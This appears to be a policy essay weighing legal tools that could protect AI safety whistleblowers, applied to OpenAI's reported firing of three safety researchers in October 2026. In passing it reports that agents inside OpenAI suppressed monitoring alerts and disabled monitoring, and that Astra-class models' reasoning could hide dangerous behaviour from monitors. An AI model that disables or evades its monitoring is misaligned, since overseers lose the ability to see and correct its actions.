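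The evaluator would have to ask the same questions every year and publish the main results, including the bad ones. Publication may discourage candid answers at AI companies, because many employees hold stock and may not want to hurt its price. It would probably be enough to publish the overall figures and send the team-level results only to a regulator, which would also make it harder to guess who said what.

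Unannounced visits matter more for checking records than for running a survey. With even a few days' notice, a company can clear a backlog of unanswered concerns. The NRC's access rule is a good model because it lets inspectors move around a site as freely as employees, without asking the operator for permission each time.

Finally, someone has to be able to act on the results. METR and Apollo can publish their findings but can't order a company to do anything. State attorneys general can issue subpoenas, but LawAI notes that California's has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, which is usually the case when staff are only afraid to speak up. At Millstone, the independent overseers were backed by an NRC order, and the closure of all three reactors gave the owners a strong reason to cooperate.

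### Is culture too vague to enforce?

Many employers would reasonably object that nobody can measure a work climate well enough to attach legal consequences to it. With groups this small, a difference as large as the fall from 75% to 40% among Dana's colleagues would turn up by chance roughly one time in eight. Answers also depend on how a question is worded and what happened that week. A round of layoffs could lower everyone's mood without making anyone less willing to report a skipped test. And if a low score led to a fine, the survey might measure how well managers had coached their staff.

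This is a good argument against fining a company for its score, but a much weaker one against measuring the climate at all, because a result too uncertain to justify a penalty can still justify a closer look. The NRC took that approach in its 2001 letter to the University of Missouri. A regulator could respond to a poor survey result at an AI developer the same way, starting with more interviews and asking for a written plan if the interviews confirmed it.

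The company's enforceable duties would then be to let the evaluator run the survey and to carry out the plan. A company that did both would not be fined if its employees were still afraid to speak, but directors and prospective employees would see that fear in the next survey's results. I think the law can't usefully go much further on climate alone, and no American AI law goes this far now.

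## How would each tool apply to OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026?

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. If OpenAI were a nuclear licensee, the NRC could within weeks have demanded sworn answers about how the dismissals affected other staff, before deciding whether they were justified. No agency has quite that power over an AI developer. Some laws might help the three researchers, but mostly if they had warned a manager or a public authority about a danger, because none clearly protects talking to an outside research group.

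### What happened and what is disputed

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine its records of the attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, traces the dismissals to a September article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Astra's design reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, and that month its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and then to show their Signal chats. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then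 a researcher at Redwood, partly through disappearing messages. It also had other reason to worry about security, because the authorities had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

The three employees say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for their dismissal, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

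| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for work, and IT never removed it as she had asked |

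OpenAI has not published its evidence against the three researchers. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by them (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

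In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They also say that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. So part of the dispute may be about whether the material was sensitive, rather than whether he shared any.

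Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a real complaint about how someone handled information and also be tired of his warnings. Whistleblower laws account for such mixed motives.

### The letter from twenty House Democrats

On October 29, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered that grounds for firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. Constantin (2026) counts 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13, in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*.

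The letter also cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. It is unclear whether either employee was among the three. If the report is accurate, at least some staff felt able to speak up before the attack, and the problem was how managers responded.

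No reply from OpenAI, and no legal complaint or suit by the three, seems to have become public. Twenty members of Congress acting on their own can't force a company to answer a letter, but a House committee could issue a subpoena.

### If OpenAI were a nuclear licensee

If the same events had happened at a company that ran nuclear reactors, the three would have until March 30, 2027, 180 days after the dismissals, to ask the Labor Department for reinstatement and back pay. They could also go to the NRC, whose Office of Investigations would investigate the company's conduct unless the two sides settled early.

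Investigators would need to determine whether 10 CFR 50.7 protects what the three did. Raising a safety concern with a manager would count. Contact with METR, a private research group, is less certain to count, because the rule names only the employer and the NRC, although its list of protected activities is open-ended. Korbak would probably have the better argument on this point, because OpenAI itself had brought METR in and a federal appeals court held in 1984 that the law protects nuclear quality inspectors who report problems as part of their job.

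The investigators would then compare OpenAI's reasons with its records:

- Did it have a written rule about Signal or outside researchers, and had it enforced that rule before?
- Did Wang ask the IT department to remove her access, and what happened to other people who kept access they no longer needed?
- Who made the decision, and what did they know about the three's safety concerns?

OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the three anyway, and messages that have disappeared can't provide it. But their absence may also make it harder for the three to show that their chats were harmless, and an investigator might ask why they had set the messages to disappear.

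All this would take a long time. The NRC cited TVA 19 months after TVA dismissed Beth Wetzel. At that pace, a citation against OpenAI would come in about May 2028.

The NRC could address the effect on the remaining staff much sooner. The letter from the three is the kind of information that could lead to a chilling-effect letter, and PSEG had 30 days to answer the one it received. Or the agency could demand a sworn statement, as it did from the University of Missouri, with a deadline of 60 days. The answer to a demand sent in mid-October would have been due in mid-December. The agency could ask what researchers may now say to METR, what managers have told staff about the dismissals, and whether people have stopped raising concerns. OpenAI could answer all these questions without conceding that it was wrong to fire anyone.

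If the NRC found retaliation, it could fine OpenAI up to about $1.1 million for three violations. A confirmatory order would probably be more useful. OpenAI shared with NPR an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with recommendations from the three, which include continuing to work with outside researchers and keeping discussion with them open. Nobody can currently hold OpenAI to the memo, but the NRC could offer to drop the case if OpenAI accepted those recommendations as binding duties, with written rules on outside contacts and a review before it dismisses anyone else from a safety team.

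A nuclear engineer would also have less need to message a private expert, because she could take her concern to an agency that employs engineers. AI researchers often depend on outside nonprofits for that expertise, but American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who talk to managers and officials.

### SB 53 and the California Labor Code

The three were probably covered employees under SB 53, assuming they worked in California, where OpenAI is based. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed who is eligible, but Korbak and Balesni probably still qualified because their job was to assess the risks of models. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. That sounds like managing risk, though OpenAI could argue that a program manager is not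 responsible for managing risk.

METR, Redwood and Greenblatt are not on SB 53's list of recipients, so a claim based only on the employees' disclosures to them would probably fail. A claim based on warnings to managers might succeed. According to Free Press Journal, the Wall Street Journal reported that the three dismissed employees had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of its models visible, but such general advocacy may be too vague to count as a report of a specific danger.

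Korbak may have had something more specific to report. He had investigated why people found the reasoning of Astra-class models harder to follow than that of earlier models. If he told a manager that such a model could hide dangerous behavior from the people monitoring it, he was describing the sort of risk the legislature had in mind. Nothing public shows whether he said this, or whether the people who fired him knew about it.

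If the three do have a claim, an early injunction under SB 53 is probably their fastest way back to work. They could cite the chilling effect on their colleagues, but their own letter would not be enough to prove it. They would need evidence from people still at OpenAI, who may not want to give it. We can't infer much from the lack of a suit after two months, since Devin Kim waited nearly nine months to sue xAI.

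The state's general whistleblower law would help the three dismissed employees if they had reported a violation of law to someone at OpenAI with authority over them or power to investigate. The penalty would be at most $30,000 for all three together, though they could also sue for damages.

The phone checks may fall under Section 980 of the Labor Code, which generally bars employers from asking workers to reveal personal messages. OpenAI would surely rely on the exception for messages that an employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. That exception lets the employer use the messages only for that investigation or a related proceeding, so it would matter whether OpenAI searched the chats for anything besides the suspected leak.

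### A suit by the attorney general

California Attorney General Rob Bonta can act without a filing from the three people dismissed. He is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which two of them investigated. His lawyers can question them under oath, and can ask OpenAI for its records of the dismissals if they are relevant to whether the company ignored warnings.

Their field is also close to the subject of his case. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta points out that OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* supports its argument by quoting current and former OpenAI employees on the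 risk of losing control of AI, so Bonta has a practical reason to care whether such people still feel able to speak.

A penalty for the dismissals themselves would be tiny. Under the Unfair Competition Law, three violations by two defendants would cost $15,000 in total. SB 53's $1 million penalty would require a broken promise in OpenAI's published framework. The internal memo's statement that OpenAI does not "terminate employees for raising concerns" would probably not count, because it isn't in the framework.

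A settlement that included a monitor and a review of future dismissals could do much more, and the two sides could sign one at any time. If OpenAI contests the case, a judgment could take years.

### EU law

The EU's Whistleblower Directive would probably not help three people who worked in California. Even a colleague in Dublin who had done the same things might not be protected, because the Directive covers reports to an employer or an authority and disclosures to the public, not a private chat with a researcher at Redwood.

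The Commission could still learn something about the dismissals. Its AI Office is already asking OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and could request every internal warning about the models involved. Because OpenAI signed the code of practice, the AI Office could also ask for the results of any staff surveys taken before and after October 1. Getting this information might take only weeks, but the Commission could not fine OpenAI just because the later survey results were worse.

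### Contractor protection and the Labor Department

The federal law that protects defense contractors' staff might cover the three because of some of OpenAI's work for the Pentagon. They would have to show that the law covers OpenAI's own employees, since the 2025 agreement was with a subsidiary. As under SB 53, they would also need to have warned a manager or someone else on the federal law's list, which does not include METR.

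They have until October 2029 to complain to the Defense Department's inspector general. If they had complained in early December 2026, the normal deadlines would lead to a decision in early July 2027.

The Labor Department probably can't help the dismissed employees, because OpenAI isn't publicly traded and their concerns don't seem to have been about shareholder fraud.

Even the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would leave much of their case unresolved. If Congress had passed it in time, they would probably have had until December 30, 2026, to complain. Their warnings to supervisors could have qualified for protection, but the bill's list of recipients does not include METR or Redwood either. Congress could also protect safety disclosures to an evaluator that the developer has invited in. That would help Korbak more than Balesni, whose case seems to involve people outside the formal investigation.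 A broader rule covering any outside expert would be harder to justify, because it could protect someone who disclosed a trade secret along with a warning.

### The tools side by side

The table shows what each tool could contribute in this case if the three had made a report that it protects.

| Tool | Detect | Investigate | Punish | Compensate | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, if OpenAI were a licensee | Inspectors ask staff | Sworn answers within weeks, findings in a year or more | Up to $372,240 per violation | Left to the Labor Department | Chilling-effect letter, then an order |
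| SB 53 and Labor Code | Internal anonymous channel | Evidence from the researchers' own suit | $10,000 per violation, if the general law applies | Damages, or an early return to work | An injunction might reassure colleagues |
| Attorney general's suit | Tips and subpoenas | Questions under oath | $15,000 for all three, or $1 million for each broken framework promise | Unlikely | Monitor, if OpenAI settles |
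| EU law | AI Office's tip channel | Requests for documents | Large fines, but not for retaliation | Not for staff in California | Only commitments that OpenAI offers |
| Contractor protection | Researchers' complaint | Inspector general, usually within 180 days | No fine | Reinstatement and damages | None without an extra contract term |
| Labor Department | None | None | None | None | None |

An attorney general's suit covers the most tasks after the NRC, but most of them only if Bonta chooses to ask about the dismissals. SB 53 could help the three soonest, but they would have to pay for a lawyer and prove what they told their managers. Both suits could proceed, since a private suit wouldn't stop Bonta from asking for a monitor.

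### How much would the fines hurt?

OpenAI is a private company, so Anthropic's figures are more convenient for judging how much a penalty would matter to a leading developer. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $2,140 per second over the quarter's 92 days.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law, one violation | $10,000 | 5 seconds |
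| NRC, one violation | $372,240 | 3 minutes |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of yearly turnover | About $2 billion | 11 days |

The EU figure assumes annual revenue of $68 billion, which is a full year at the same rate. The Commission uses the previous year's turnover, so the maximum would be lower for a fast-growing company. If OpenAI had earned a quarter as much the year before, the maximum would be about $510 million, or less than three days of current revenue. The Commission can't impose this fine for firing a researcher, though it is still the only fine here large enough to matter to the company's finances.

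These comparisons use revenue rather than profit, so they understate the burden of a fine. They also leave out the chance that the company avoids the fine. A company that expects to pay a $1 million penalty one time in ten might treat it as a cost of $100,000, which is about two months' pay for a typical engineer at Anthropic.

The NRC's maximum penalty looks almost as small as California's, but reactor owners also risk a long shutdown, and AI developers face no similar threat over how they treat staff.

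Damages can be much larger than the American fines because they depend on what the employee lost. If three researchers each lost $2 million in stock, about what Daniel Kokotajlo once stood to lose at OpenAI, the company could owe $6 million. That is only 47 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. But a suit lets the researchers' lawyers read internal messages and question executives under oath, which a company may want to avoid more than the payment.

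Publicity works faster than any of the legal tools. Twenty members of Congress were asking questions within a month of the dismissals, when an ordinary whistleblower case would barely have started. A company that is about to sell shares or wants government contracts has good reason to care about that kind of attention.

Losing staff could cost more than everything else. According to the letter from the three, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for "pacing", Wang's term for slowing AI development so that safety can keep up. Those employees might weigh a dispute like this one when deciding where to work. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's revenue lost enough of them to delay a new model by a week, and that model would have brought in a tenth of the developer's revenue. The delay would cost about $130 million, or 130 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

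These pressures are unreliable, though. News about a dismissal embarrasses the company, but the remaining employees also learn from it what happened to their colleagues. The people who resign in protest may be those most likely to report the next problem, and some managers might be glad to see them go. Publicity also helps people reporters already know. If Dana lost her job over one skipped test, Congress would probably never hear about it.
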